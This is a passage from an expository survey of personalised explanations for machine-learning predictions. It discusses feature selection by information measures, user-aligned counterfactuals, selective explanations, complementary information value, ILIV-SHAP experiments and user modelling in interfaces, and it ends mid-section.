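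When nothing is known about an applicant, the most informative single question is whether they have a guarantor. But Anna is asking about a particular applicant. For Anna, this applicant's high income makes approval certain, while the missing guarantor makes it less likely, even though income and guarantor are equally informative on average among applicants with low debt.

The regression also introduces an error, because a weighted sum cannot express that a high income helps only when the debt is low. Income explains one-fifteenth of the variance in the decision with or without debt in the equation, so the algorithm does not detect that knowing the debt makes income more informative.

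The choice of $u$ matters at least as much. If $u$ contained all of an applicant's features, every explanation would carry zero bits, even for an applicant who had never seen the rule, because the features determine the decision. Using the user's own guess as $u$ works better. Suppose an applicant has never heard of guarantors and thinks that the bank approves only people with high income and low debt. A guess of "approved" is then always right. In the other three-quarters of cases, the decision depends entirely on the guarantor, so the guarantor carries 0.75 bits, and income and debt carry none. The method can therefore point to a feature that the applicant didn't know existed, but only if someone has collected the applicant's guesses for many cases.

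*MCIR* (2026) also uses conditional mutual information, but it conditions on related features instead of on the user, so its scores are not personalized. A feature scores zero if related features already carry the same information about the output, even if the user doesn't know the values of those features.

### Choosing features case by case

Karner (2026), in *Information Theory for Personalised Explainable AI*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, objects that Jung and Nardelli's algorithm selects the same features for every case. Karner trains a neural network to pick $k$ features for each case $x$. The ideal choice is the set $s$ whose values make the predictor's actual output most probable to someone with background $u$:

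$$s^*(x)=\arg\max_{|s|=k}\ \log p(\hat y\mid x_s,u)$$

With $k=1$, this criterion selects income for Anna and debt for Ben. The probability it maximises is the same as Halpern's $\beta$ in the loan example, so it selects the set of a given size that comes closest to being sufficient. With $k=2$, "income high, debt low" and "income high, no guarantor" tie as explanations for Anna, since both make approval certain. Karner acknowledges that the criterion selects for new information but doesn't prevent repeating what the user already knows.

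Karner tested the idea on simulated users of linear models with 16 features. Exact solutions were informative for users ranging from one who always named the most important features to one who always named the least important. The trained networks, however, could reveal the output through their choice of features instead of the features' values. Suppose two features are each +1 or −1 and the predictor returns their product. A network that may show only one feature could show the first whenever the output is +1 and the second whenever it is −1. The user could then infer the output from which feature is shown, even though the feature's value alone carries no information about it. The network would score perfectly even though its explanations are useless. Karner found no practical training method that prevents this.

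In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) distinguish sophisticated readers, who draw conclusions from both the displayed values and the choice of features, from naive readers, who consider only the values. They prove that a selection designed for sophisticated readers can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones. Finding the best selection for sophisticated readers is also computationally intractable, even if the system may show only one feature. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive readers.

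If the features are independent and each is either 0 or 1, the best way to convey a whole case to a naive reader is to show the features with the largest values of $(x_i-p_i)^2$, where $x_i$ is the feature's actual value and $p_i$ is the probability the reader gave to a value of 1. This quantity measures how much the feature's value surprises the reader, and it is zero for a fact the reader already knew.

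Guo and Spiess tested a version for related features using survey data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis. A simulated reader knew the averages and correlations in the area and had to estimate each home's price and other characteristics. The table gives the reader's error, scaled so that showing no features gives an error of 1.

| Features shown | Same features for every home | Features chosen for each home |
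|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| All 43 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Ten well-chosen features worked better than all 43, which seems to strongly support selection. But the program had each home's reported value when it chose, so it could pick the features that led the reader towards that value and omit those that led away from it. An explainer is in a similar position, since it has the predictor's output. Both this program and Karner's criterion favour features that make the known answer look likely. That suits a reader who wants to understand a correct output, but if the output is wrong, the omitted features may be the ones that would have raised doubts.

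### Favouring the features a user expects

*Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations* (Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues, 2022) addresses explanations that mean little to the people who receive them. In its example, a patient could lower their predicted risk of diabetes by reducing their blood sugar by 0.5 g/L and eating 50 g more carbohydrate. A patient who thinks in terms of exercise and weight would better understand advice to run 30 minutes longer and lose 2 kg.

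Many explanation methods search for the candidate with the lowest penalty, such as the altered case closest to the original. Jeyasothy and colleagues add a term for incompatibility with $E$, the set of features the user has in mind:

$$e^*=\arg\min_{e}\ \text{agg}\bigl(\text{penalty}_x(e),\ \text{incompatibility}_x(e,E)\bigr)$$

The function "agg" combines the two terms, for instance as a weighted sum. Jeyasothy and colleagues offer two opposite definitions of incompatibility. The first counts the features in the explanation that are outside $E$, which favours explanations in the user's own terms. The second counts those inside $E$, which favours explanations that add to what the user knows. If $E$ contains only debt, the first definition favours telling Anna about the debt, and the second favours telling her about the income. The researchers suggest that agreement with the user's knowledge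 may increase confidence in an explanation, and that new features may increase knowledge. The formula allows either aim, so the designer has to choose between them.

They developed the option of agreement into a method for counterfactual explanations called KICE, which minimises

$$\lVert x-e\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{i\notin E}(x_i-e_i)^2$$

Here $e$ is an altered case with a different output, and $\lambda$ sets the extra penalty for changing an unfamiliar feature. On a breast cancer dataset, the nearest altered case had an average squared distance of 8.8, of which 7.3 came from unfamiliar features. KICE reduced the unfamiliar part to 1.3 while increasing the total only to 10.7. When only familiar features could change, the total rose to 22.4, and the search found no solution in 11 per cent of cases.

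Mildly preferring familiar features therefore sacrifices much less than banning the others. The "familiar" features were those used by a small decision tree trained on the same data, and the researchers chose $\lambda$ to produce interesting results. No people took part, so the experiment measures how much is sacrificed for agreement but not whether users benefit from it.

### Learning from people which features are relevant

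In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested selection on people. They asked participants which features were relevant in a small sample of cases and used the answers to adjust explanations of new ones. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI system, which the researchers trained on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes (it was right about 85 per cent of the time). LIME selected the ten most important words in each review, which appeared in blue if they counted towards a positive verdict and in red if towards a negative one.

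The first study had 118 participants in three groups. One group saw the ordinary explanations. The other two first gave input on ten reviews, either by writing down the words they considered important or by agreeing or disagreeing with the words that LIME had highlighted. The researchers used roughly 100 labels per person to train a simple model that predicted whether that person would find a given word relevant. In the 20 new reviews that followed, highlighted words turned grey if the model predicted that the participant would find them irrelevant.

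Selection did not significantly improve accuracy or reduce reliance on the AI. Participants who had given input found the AI more useful and felt they understood it better, but also found the task more mentally demanding. People who responded to LIME's highlights marked an average of 52 different words as relevant, while those who wrote down their own words produced only 11, mostly positive ones. As a result, the models trained on the written words often greyed out useful words such as "best".

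Everyone in the first study had judged the same 20 reviews, and the errors clustered in two of them. The second study, with 161 people, therefore gave some participants a random selection of reviews, half of which the AI had misclassified. Participants gave no input this time. One shared model, trained on the majority view of the people who had responded to LIME's highlights, determined which words to grey out for everyone.

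| Random reviews in the second study | Ordinary explanations | Selective explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |

These figures imply that people agreed with correct predictions about equally often in both groups (94 and 95 per cent), so the improvement came almost entirely from catching errors. Selection again made no significant difference to accuracy for other participants in the second study, who judged the original 20 reviews, so the benefit evidently depends on which reviews people judge.

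In both studies, selective explanations improved people's sense of understanding. Ratings for usefulness rose only when people had given input. Speed also rose slightly only in that case, but the gain was not statistically significant. Lai and colleagues attribute these gains to practice with the task and a feeling of control. That is plausible, but neither study isolates the effect of giving input, because no group gave input and then saw ordinary explanations. Giving input cannot explain the gain in accuracy, because the people who benefited had given none. That gain also came from a single shared model rather than personal ones.

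*CafGa* (2025) gives users still more control by letting them customise the importance scores for a language model themselves.

### When the unexpected feature reveals a fault

Jung and Nardelli's approach drops what the user knows, while KICE and Lai's experiments favour what the user expects. Part of this conflict disappears when knowing a feature's value is separated from knowing what the feature means. Anna knows the value of the applicant's debt, while the patient in the diabetes example knows what weight and exercise are. A system can leave out values the user knows and still describe the rest in terms the user understands, as "the income is high" does for Anna. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) combines the two aims in a prompt for explaining predictions to students, where the causes given should be relevant to the student and include information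 the student doesn't already have.

Lai's participants instead gave their opinion of which words ought to count. Choosing features by those opinions does conflict with novelty when a predictor relies on a feature it shouldn't use. In Liu and Lorini's example, the bank turned Alice down because she was not male and owned no property. A loan officer who believes that sex has nothing to do with creditworthiness would mark it as irrelevant, and the system would then play it down. The officer's prior knowledge would therefore help to hide a bad prediction, although LIME was designed on the assumption that such knowledge would help users spot them.

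An information-based approach would handle this case better. Suppose the officer assumes that the bank lends to anyone who has a job and owns property, and to nobody else. The officer therefore expects the bank to refuse Alice. With this assumption as background, Karner's criterion would select her sex, because only that feature of the three makes the refusal certain.

Lai and colleagues recognise that selecting features can make an explanation less faithful to the predictor. They greyed words out instead of removing them so that users could still see what the AI had relied on. This makes the omission less serious, though the experiments did not measure whether people paid attention to the grey words. For uses such as debugging, Lai and colleagues suggest keeping the original explanation and adding extra highlights.

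The better defence of selection is that people caught more of the AI's errors when the system played down unexpected words by showing them in grey. In reviews that the AI had misjudged, selection raised the share of coloured words supporting the correct answer from 35.9 to 43.5 per cent. People may have taken the grey words as a sign that the AI had reasoned badly, or they may have followed the remaining colours, which reflected earlier participants' views more and the AI's reasoning less. It is unclear from the study which explanation is right. If the second is, selection improved decisions partly by giving a less complete account of the AI's reasoning.

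It also helped that almost anyone can judge the tone of a film review. Lai and colleagues say it is unclear whether the benefit would remain if the people giving input knew little about the task. In medicine, a predictor might have learned a real pattern that doctors don't know about, and a filter based on their expectations would hide it.

Catching a wrong decision is also different from finding a fault in the predictor. The loan officer might agree that Alice should be refused a loan because she owns no property, and never look for another reason. A tidier explanation could make a biased predictor look sensible to someone in this position. The participants' stronger sense of understanding doesn't rule this out, because Lai and colleagues did not test what people had understood.

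Another reply is that the choice of features should depend on the explanation's purpose. Lai and colleagues' framework includes a goal called abnormality, which prioritizes features the user would find surprising. They recommend it for engineers looking for errors and analysts looking for new patterns. For auditors checking for bias, "relevant" features would be traits such as race and gender. The same kind of user model could serve all these people, because a system that predicts someone will find a feature irrelevant can use that prediction to hide the feature or to highlight it. But Lai and colleagues assign loan officers the ordinary goal of relevance, and an officer who doesn't suspect a fault has no reason to ask for anything else.

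The choice of features also depends on how the user learns over time. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) models a person who gradually learns how much each feature matters. A system can show features the person already interprets correctly, which helps with the current decision, or more informative ones that they still misjudge. The faster the person learns, the more reason there is to show the informative features. A doctor who uses a predictor every day might therefore benefit from unfamiliar features that would only confuse a patient who sees one result.

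Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose pairing explanations that overlap a little, so that the second adds something new but the reader can still connect it to the first. For a predicted risk of heart attack, importance scores might show that cholesterol contributed most, and a counterfactual might show that small changes in blood pressure and exercise would lower the risk. The paper includes no user study. In the interviews for *Explanation Navigator*, people often ignored the extra displays.

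A system can also reorder an explanation without leaving anything out. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) proposes arranging the sentences of a recommendation's explanation according to how the user has interpreted earlier texts. An explanation based on importance scores could list familiar features first, then a clearly marked group of features that had a large effect but would surprise the user. Alice's sex would then appear under a warning instead of in grey. The system would use the scores to find the features with a large effect and the user model to predict which of them the user would not expect.

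A system would need a strict threshold for marking features as surprising. The words Lai's models most often greyed out included "this", "is" and "movie", and if a system flagged all such words, users would soon learn to ignore its warnings. Some flagged words might not reflect faults in the predictor, since LIME only approximates it. Before warning a user about a surprising feature, a system should change that feature and check that the predictor's output changes.

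## Scoring features by what they add to a person's own decisions

Lai and colleagues asked people which words mattered to them, and Jung and Nardelli's method requires someone to collect a user's guesses. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, infer what information people use from their past decisions. They reason that if people use a piece of information, their decisions will vary with it. For example, a loan officer who considers debt will reject applicants with high debts more often. If the officer's decisions hardly vary with debt, even though debt helps to predict who will repay, the officer could probably make better decisions by considering it.

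### What information is worth

The method starts by giving every decision a payoff. In the researchers' example, a person decides whether to take an umbrella. The payoff is −50 for carrying one on a dry day, −100 for going without one in the rain, and 0 for the right choice. Taking the umbrella is then best whenever the chance of rain is above 1/3.

A signal $V$ is anything a decision-maker might observe, such as the temperature or an AI system's forecast. The rational benchmark $R(V)$ is the best average payoff that anyone could get by acting on that signal:

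$$R(V)=\mathbb E_{v}\Bigl[\max_{d}\ \mathbb E\bigl[u(d,\omega)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

Here $u(d,\omega)$ is the payoff of decision $d$ when the state of the world is $\omega$. The formula describes an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely each state is after each value of the signal and always makes the best choice.

Suppose there are four equally common kinds of morning.

| Sky | Air pressure | Chance of rain | Best choice | Average payoff |
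|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy | Low | 80% | Take umbrella | −10 |
| Cloudy | High | 20% | Leave it | −20 |
| Clear | Low | 40% | Take umbrella | −30 |
| Clear | High | 0% | Leave it | 0 |

Someone who knows both the sky and the pressure can average −15. Someone who knows neither faces a 35 per cent chance of rain, so their best option is to take the umbrella every day, which averages −32.5.

Now suppose a commuter looks only at the sky and takes an umbrella when it is cloudy. An ideal decision-maker who saw nothing but the commuter's choices, $D$, could get −22.5. If they also saw the air pressure, they could get −15. The difference is what Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, call the complementary value of the pressure:

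$$\text{complementary value of }V=R(D\cup V)-R(D)$$

In this case it is 7.5. The state of the sky would be worth 10 to someone with no information, but its complementary value is 0 because the commuter's choices already reflect it.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) applies the same subtraction to AI advice and concludes that a more accurate AI system may be no more useful to an expert if it has improved only on things the expert already knew. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, emphasize how the AI system's errors relate to the person's. If the two are negatively correlated, some ways of combining the two predictions guarantee an improvement in expected utility.

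$R(D)$ can be higher than the payoff the person gets. Suppose another commuter misreads the sky and takes an umbrella only when it is clear. This commuter averages −45, which is worse than taking an umbrella every day. But their choices reveal the state of the sky just as well, so $R(D)$ is still −22.5 and the sky still has a complementary value of 0. The measure can therefore detect information that someone ignores, but not information they use badly.

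### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from the scores

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025) use the rational benchmark to evaluate explanations. They argue that an explanation is valuable only if it improves results in a specific task. They first ask what it could do for an ideal reasoner who sees the features $X$ and the model's prediction $\hat Y$, and knows how both relate to the state of the world.

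SHAP scores are worth nothing to such a reasoner. A program calculates them from the features and the model, so they follow from what the reasoner already has. If $z$ is the explanation for a case with features $x$ and prediction $\hat y$, then for every state $\omega$

$$p(\omega\mid x,\hat y,z)=p(\omega\mid x,\hat y)$$

The probabilities stay the same, so the best decision does too, and $R(X\cup\hat Y\cup Z)=R(X\cup\hat Y)$. The prediction likewise adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who has the features, because the model calculates it from them.

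This result doesn't apply to a loan applicant who has never seen the bank's rule, because the proof assumes that the reasoner already knows it. SHAP scores depend on the predictor's outputs for other people, so this applicant can use the scores to work out the average output, as Günther and colleagues showed.

For someone who has the features and the model, scores can help only by making the information easier to use. Hullman and colleagues describe two ways they could do this. A person with a vague idea of how the features relate to the outcome might find the scores easier to interpret than the raw features. A person who understands the features but combines them badly could use the scores to decide how far to trust the prediction, by checking whether the model relied on the same features they would have. Suppose someone values a house at $160,000, the model predicts $134,900, and the scores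 lead them to judge the prediction 70 per cent likely to be right. Giving the prediction a weight of 70 per cent and their own estimate 30 per cent produces a value of about $142,400.

In both cases, people need some prior knowledge to benefit. Someone who does not know what makes houses expensive cannot tell whether the model relied on sensible features. Hullman and colleagues conclude that this person needs direct information about the outcome, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. Although they define explanation by its effect on decisions, they largely agree with Miller that the value of a chart of scores depends on what the reader already believes.

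### Three measures of an explanation's value

Hullman and colleagues propose three measures. In the formulas, $H$ stands for the predictions people make on their own.

- The theoretic value, $R(X)-R(\emptyset)$, is how much an ideal decision-maker gains from knowing the features of each case.
- The human-complementary value, $R(H\cup X)-R(H)$, is how much the features add for an ideal decision-maker who already has people's predictions.
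- The behavioural value is the difference in performance between real people with the explanation and real people without it.

In an example task for these measures, an estate agent estimates house prices. The features are the year of construction, the number of bedrooms and the building material, and a model rates the condition of the house. Knowing the features reduces an ideal decision-maker's average error by 24.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 22.4 to 26.1). If the ideal decision-maker already has people's price estimates, the features reduce the error by only 9 points (8.1 to 9.9). People's estimates therefore already contain much, but not all, of the information the features provide.

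As defined, the theoretic and human-complementary values don't depend on the explanation, so they would be the same for SHAP, LIME or a chart of random numbers. They measure how much room a task leaves for improvement, which is useful to know before running an experiment. In a blog post, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman recommends checking both values first, then testing the explanation on people and comparing the effect with those values. Otherwise, a disappointing result might mean only that the task left little room for improvement.

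The behavioural value can be negative if the explanation makes people's decisions worse. It can also exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation do worse than they would by making the same choice every time, as the second commuter did.

The results also depend heavily on the payoffs. In one of Hullman and colleagues' examples, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy. An unnecessary biopsy has a payoff of −100, doing nothing has a payoff of −10, and a biopsy that finds the disease has a payoff of 0. A biopsy is worthwhile only if the probability of disease is above 90 per cent, so an explanation that raises the doctor's estimate from 50 to 80 per cent has no value.

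Hearing about the high income can also be worth nothing to Anna, as Carla's full explanation was under Harding and colleagues' measure. If Anna gets a point for correctly guessing the bank's decision, she will guess approval whether or not she hears about the income. If she instead stated a probability and her penalty were the squared error, hearing about the income would reduce that penalty from 1/16 to 0.

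A reader of Hullman's post pointed out that an explanation can also change what someone wants to achieve. If a loan officer learns that the AI system rejected an applicant because it predicted that being transgender would reduce the applicant's job security, the officer might approve the loan. This explanation could appear harmful if the payoff counts only repayments, and so could an explanation of why the bank in Liu and Lorini's example turned Alice down. Hullman agreed that a full account of explanation should cover cases in which the stated payoffs are wrong.

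Hullman and colleagues apply the same framework to spotting fake reviews, judging the tone of reviews and auditing language models. In the audit, the auditor must decide whether a model learned from toxic comments, and the explanation describes up to five of the model's internal features. A second language model stood in for the human auditor, so the audit can't show how much people would benefit.

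### Information that people overlook

Comparing people's decisions with an AI system's predictions can show what each misses. Guo and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or deepfakes. Participants first gave a probability on their own and could then revise it after seeing a prediction from an AI system that was about 65 per cent accurate.

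The AI system's predictions contained about 65 per cent of the value available from all the signals together, while people's unaided judgments contained about 15 per cent. After people saw the predictions, their judgments contained only about 30 per cent, so they would have done better if they had copied the predictions. Similarly, a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which Guo and Spiess cite, found that people working with AI systems did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

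In their 2024 analysis, Guo and colleagues also looked at seven visible features of the videos. A flickering face had the highest complementary value for people and the lowest for the AI system, which suggests that the system already used this clue and people mostly didn't. Seeing the prediction alone did little to help people use it. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should draw attention to such features.

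The presence of a person with dark skin, by contrast, would have added more to the AI system's predictions than to people's judgments. Decision records alone cannot show whether people judged videos by skin colour or by something else that varied with it.

In a second analysis, of chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues found that each of the five image models they tested would have added at least 20 per cent of the total available value to radiologists' reports. To address the problem of choosing payoffs, they repeated the comparison with a range of payoff functions, each with a different probability at which the doctor should switch actions. The same model was the most informative for every function. However, the researchers had reduced each written report to a set of labels, so the analysis may have underestimated what the radiologists knew.

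### Applying the Shapley formula to complementary value

Guo and colleagues developed ILIV-SHAP, a method for scoring features based on complementary value. ILIV stands for instance-level agent-complementary information value, the value of a particular piece of information in a particular kind of case.

Suppose the model predicts a price $p$ for a house. Consider all the houses for which it predicts $p$, and imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees a person's own estimate for each one. Let $r_p(q)$ be this decision-maker's average payoff if someone tells them that the model's prediction is $q$, and $r_p(\emptyset)$ their payoff if nobody tells them anything. Then

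$$\text{ILIV}_p(q)=r_p(q)-r_p(\emptyset)$$

The value is highest when $q=p$, because a false report of the prediction can't improve an ideal decision.

ILIV-SHAP puts this value into the Shapley formula in place of the model's output. Let $g(S)$ be the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ have their actual values, and let $w_S$ be the weights that SHAP uses. The score of feature $i$ is

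$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}w_S\,\bigl[\text{ILIV}_p\bigl(g(S\cup\{i\})\bigr)-\text{ILIV}_p\bigl(g(S)\bigr)\bigr]$$

SHAP measures how far each feature moves the prediction. ILIV-SHAP measures how much that movement would improve a decision that already takes the person's own judgment into account. A feature can have a large SHAP score and a small ILIV-SHAP score if people already consider it in their own judgment.

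One screen from the experiment listed a feature labelled "Feature Y" first, even though it reduced the predicted price by only $6,200 and the lack of a fireplace reduced it by $13,300. The dollar amounts were ordinary SHAP scores, but ILIV-SHAP determined the order of the features and which rows to highlight. The user model therefore changed the emphasis without hiding anything, much as Lai and colleagues did with grey words. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits the basic problems of SHAP.

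### The house-price experiment

Guo and colleagues tested the method on 421 people in the United States. Each participant estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, from six features, then revised the estimates after seeing a model's predictions. The researchers had disguised two of the features, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changed their scales so that participants couldn't interpret them.

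One model used all six features, with noise added to make it less accurate. The other used only the four that participants could understand. The two were almost equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3 and 14.5 per cent, but the six-feature model had a higher complementary value, at 4.6 percentage points against 2.0.

Participants saw the predictions with no explanation, with SHAP scores, or with SHAP scores and ILIV-SHAP highlights. The table shows how much their average error fell between the two rounds, in percentage points.

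| Model | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP and ILIV-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six features | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Four features | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

SHAP scores alone made no noticeable difference with either model. Adding the highlights to the six-feature model's scores reduced the error by about one more point, a significant improvement over both SHAP alone (p = 0.002) and no explanation (p = 0.010). But the tests seem to have treated each participant's 12 answers as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

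With the four-feature model, the highlights appear to have done harm. People who saw them improved by about one point less than people who saw no explanation, and the 95 per cent intervals for the two groups don't overlap. Guo and colleagues had predicted that the highlights would help with the more complementary model, and did not report a test of this difference. Possibly the highlights marked features that participants already understood, such as the year of construction, and led them to count those features twice. The result makes it unlikely that highlighting helps simply by making a table easier to read.

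The experiment gives weaker support to the idea that complementary value can identify the better model for a team. Across all three kinds of explanation, error fell by 6.24 points with the six-feature model and 5.96 with the four-feature one, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.555). Without an explanation, people improved slightly more with the four-feature model, so they apparently needed an explanation to benefit from the information in the six-feature model.

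Guo and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because they built the complementarity into it. All the participants lacked the same information, and the researchers knew in advance what it was. In real work, people may also have information that the model lacks, such as a smell of damp in the house.

### An average user or a particular one

ILIV-SHAP's user model represents an average user. Guo and colleagues calculated the highlights from decisions that other people made before the experiment and did not adapt them to individual participants. This was reasonable when nobody could interpret Feature X or Feature Y. At the bank, income and debt would probably both have some complementary value, so Anna and Ben would see the same two features highlighted.

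A personal version would need many decisions by the same person and their outcomes. A radiologist or a loan officer may have such a record, but an applicant who asks about a single loan does not. Even the loan officer's record would have gaps, because a bank doesn't find out whether the people it turned down would have repaid. A person's knowledge can also change from case to case. Anna's past decisions might show that she usually checks debt, but not whether she has seen this applicant's debt.

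*ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) starts from the AI system's recommendation instead of the person's decisions. It trains a language model to pick out findings in a text that would improve on the recommendation. For example, if an image model has estimated a patient's risk of heart problems from an X-ray, the language model looks in the radiologist's report for relevant findings that the estimate doesn't reflect. Training rewards the language model in proportion to how much its findings raise the best attainable payoff, and gives no reward for findings that aren't in the report. The paper reports that the model's output improved people's decisions in a controlled study of content moderation. Starting from the recommendation avoids having to model the person, but the output may repeat things the person has already noticed.

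### Comparing scores with a placebo

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked whether importance scores work better than meaningless ones. They showed 796 online workers explanations of two models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings in New York. One model was trained on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles, so the first was more accurate. Participants had to choose the more accurate model in each of ten comparisons.

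Some participants saw SHAP scores, and others saw the coefficients of either a ridge or a lasso linear regression. A control group saw random numbers in the same kind of bar chart. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Features in the data | SHAP | Lasso | Ridge | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 52.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 | 49.5 |
| 27 | 69.5 | 54.3 | 46.7 | 60.2 |
| Both combined | 61.6 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 54.8 |

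With 27 features, people who saw random scores were right 60 per cent of the time. Without this control group, readers could easily have credited a similar result to any explanation being tested. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these participants chose the model with the smaller displayed error for the listing, although the instructions warned against it. That strategy would have given the right answer in five of the ten comparisons with 19 features and six of the ten with 27, close to the participants' actual results.

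SHAP beat the placebo by about 9 points with 27 features but by only 3 with 19. Ridge coefficients did much worse than the placebo with 27 features but better with 19. The number of features shown, from 1 to 19, had no clear effect on whether people chose correctly, which suggests that shorter explanations are not automatically better. The particular listing mattered more than almost anything else the researchers measured.

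Choosing between two models is a different task from estimating a price, and the participants were novices, so the study doesn't show that SHAP is useless to an expert. But it shows the need for a control that looks like an explanation and contains no information. The house-price experiment lacked one. A group that saw highlights on randomly chosen rows would have shown whether the choice of features caused the extra point.

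### Effects on real work

In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations rarely affect how people work, and that users often generate them and then discard them. They had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77 per cent proposed a new method and 56 per cent claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11 per cent included a study with users. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent of them.

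They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, most often feature attribution. Some 38 per cent had trouble fitting explanations into their workflows, and 44 per cent did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Yet 44 per cent said that explanations had helped significantly and another 32 per cent moderately, mostly with tasks such as understanding data and debugging. These answers seem to conflict with the claim that explanations rarely make a difference. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that people can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand. Both are possible, but the answers may also mean that scores are more useful to people who build models than to people who make decisions with them.

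Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend using automated measures of an explanation only after checking that they predict how well people perform a particular task. Guo and colleagues made a rough check of this kind for complementary value, using existing data on 1,088 people who made yes/no predictions in four tasks before and after receiving an AI system's advice. Both columns of the table are in units of mean squared error.

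| Task | Complementary value of the advice | Fall in people's error |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 |

People gained most in the task where the advice had the highest complementary value, but of the two tasks where that value was lowest, they gained more in the one with the lower value. Four tasks are too few to show how reliable the measure is. In all four, people's error fell by far less than the complementary value of the advice.

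## Interfaces that estimate and update a model of the user

ILIV-SHAP computes its highlights in advance from other people's decisions. An interface could instead build a model of the person using it from their answers to questions and a record of what happens after each explanation. At the bank, it would have to detect within a minute or two that Ben already knows the applicant's income.

### Where information about the user comes from

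Schneider and Handali (2019), in *Personalized Explanation for Machine Learning*, distinguish data that a system already holds from data it collects only to personalise explanations. A shopping site already has its customers' histories, so using them takes no effort from the customers. Other systems have to ask users for information, which can involve anything from answering a few simple questions to commenting repeatedly on draft explanations.

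| Source | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declared profile | Vocabulary, preferred detail, likely purpose | Which facts about this case the person knows |
| Test questions | Whether the person knows a fact or can predict an output | Anything the questions don't cover |
| Behaviour, such as pages opened | Which facts the person has probably seen | Whether they took them in |
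| Conversation | Goals, expectations and mistaken beliefs | Whatever the person doesn't think to mention |

In *Toward Personalized XAI*, Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019) used several of these sources at once to study students using a tutoring program that teaches an algorithm for solving problems with constraints. The program gives hints to students who seem to be learning slowly, and students can view up to six pages explaining why and how it chose a hint. Before using the program, students took tests of eleven characteristics, including reading proficiency, visual memory and personality. The researchers then logged their clicks and tracked their eye movements. Among the 24 students who opened the explanations, attention to them ranged from less than a second to 140 seconds per hint. These differences are hard to interpret because a long look can mean interest or confusion.

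*Mind Modeling* (Gena, 2026) suggests keeping several interpretations of a user's behavior open. In Gena's example, a robot notices that an elderly person hesitates and doesn't mention their medication. The person may believe they have already taken it, may have forgotten, or may be avoiding the subject. The robot assigns a confidence to each possibility and asks a tactful question before acting on any. Gena lists over-interpretation and intrusion into privacy among the risks, and recommends letting users see and contest what a system has inferred. The proposal has not yet been tested empirically.

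Some user models are much more intrusive than others. Schneider and Handali contrast a person's IQ, which is highly sensitive, with their preferred type of explanation, which is fairly harmless. Bahel, Sriram and Conati plan to detect personality traits automatically from clicks and eye movements (*Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, 2024). A bank that did this to its applicants would learn things it might be tempted to use in lending. A record that Ben has seen the applicant's income is less revealing, and the bank can delete it when Ben closes the file.

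### An exchange with Ben

Suppose Ben works at the bank, knows its rule, and asks the interface why the predictor approved the loan. The interface starts by assigning equal probability to the user knowing only the debt (like Anna), only the income (like Ben), or neither (like Carla).

The log shows that Ben opened the page with the applicant's income. Suppose that 80 per cent of people who know the income have opened this page, and so have 20 per cent of those who don't, because some people open it and miss the figure. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person is in Ben's position rises from 1/3 to 2/3, and the other two possibilities fall to 1/6 each.

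If the interface mentioned only the low debt, there would be a one-in-three chance that it left out a fact Ben needs. So it first asks whether Ben already knows the applicant's income. Ben says yes, which leaves one of the three possibilities. The interface then replies that the debt is low and that this, together with the high income, guarantees approval with or without a guarantor.

If the interface had skipped the question and told Ben that the income was high, he would have answered that he already knew that, which would also have ruled out the other two possibilities. A failed explanation can therefore be as informative as a test question, but only if the interface records which fact failed to help. If it treated every complaint as a request for simpler language, it would tell Ben about the income again in shorter sentences.

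The interface can then check whether Ben has understood by asking whether the bank would approve someone with the same income, high debt and no guarantor. The right answer is no, so if Ben says yes, he probably has the rule wrong, perhaps because he thinks a high income is always enough. More facts about this applicant won't correct that, so the interface should explain the rule. To reach this conclusion, the interface must have given some initial probability to gaps that were not on its list, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero.

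### What the interface can adapt

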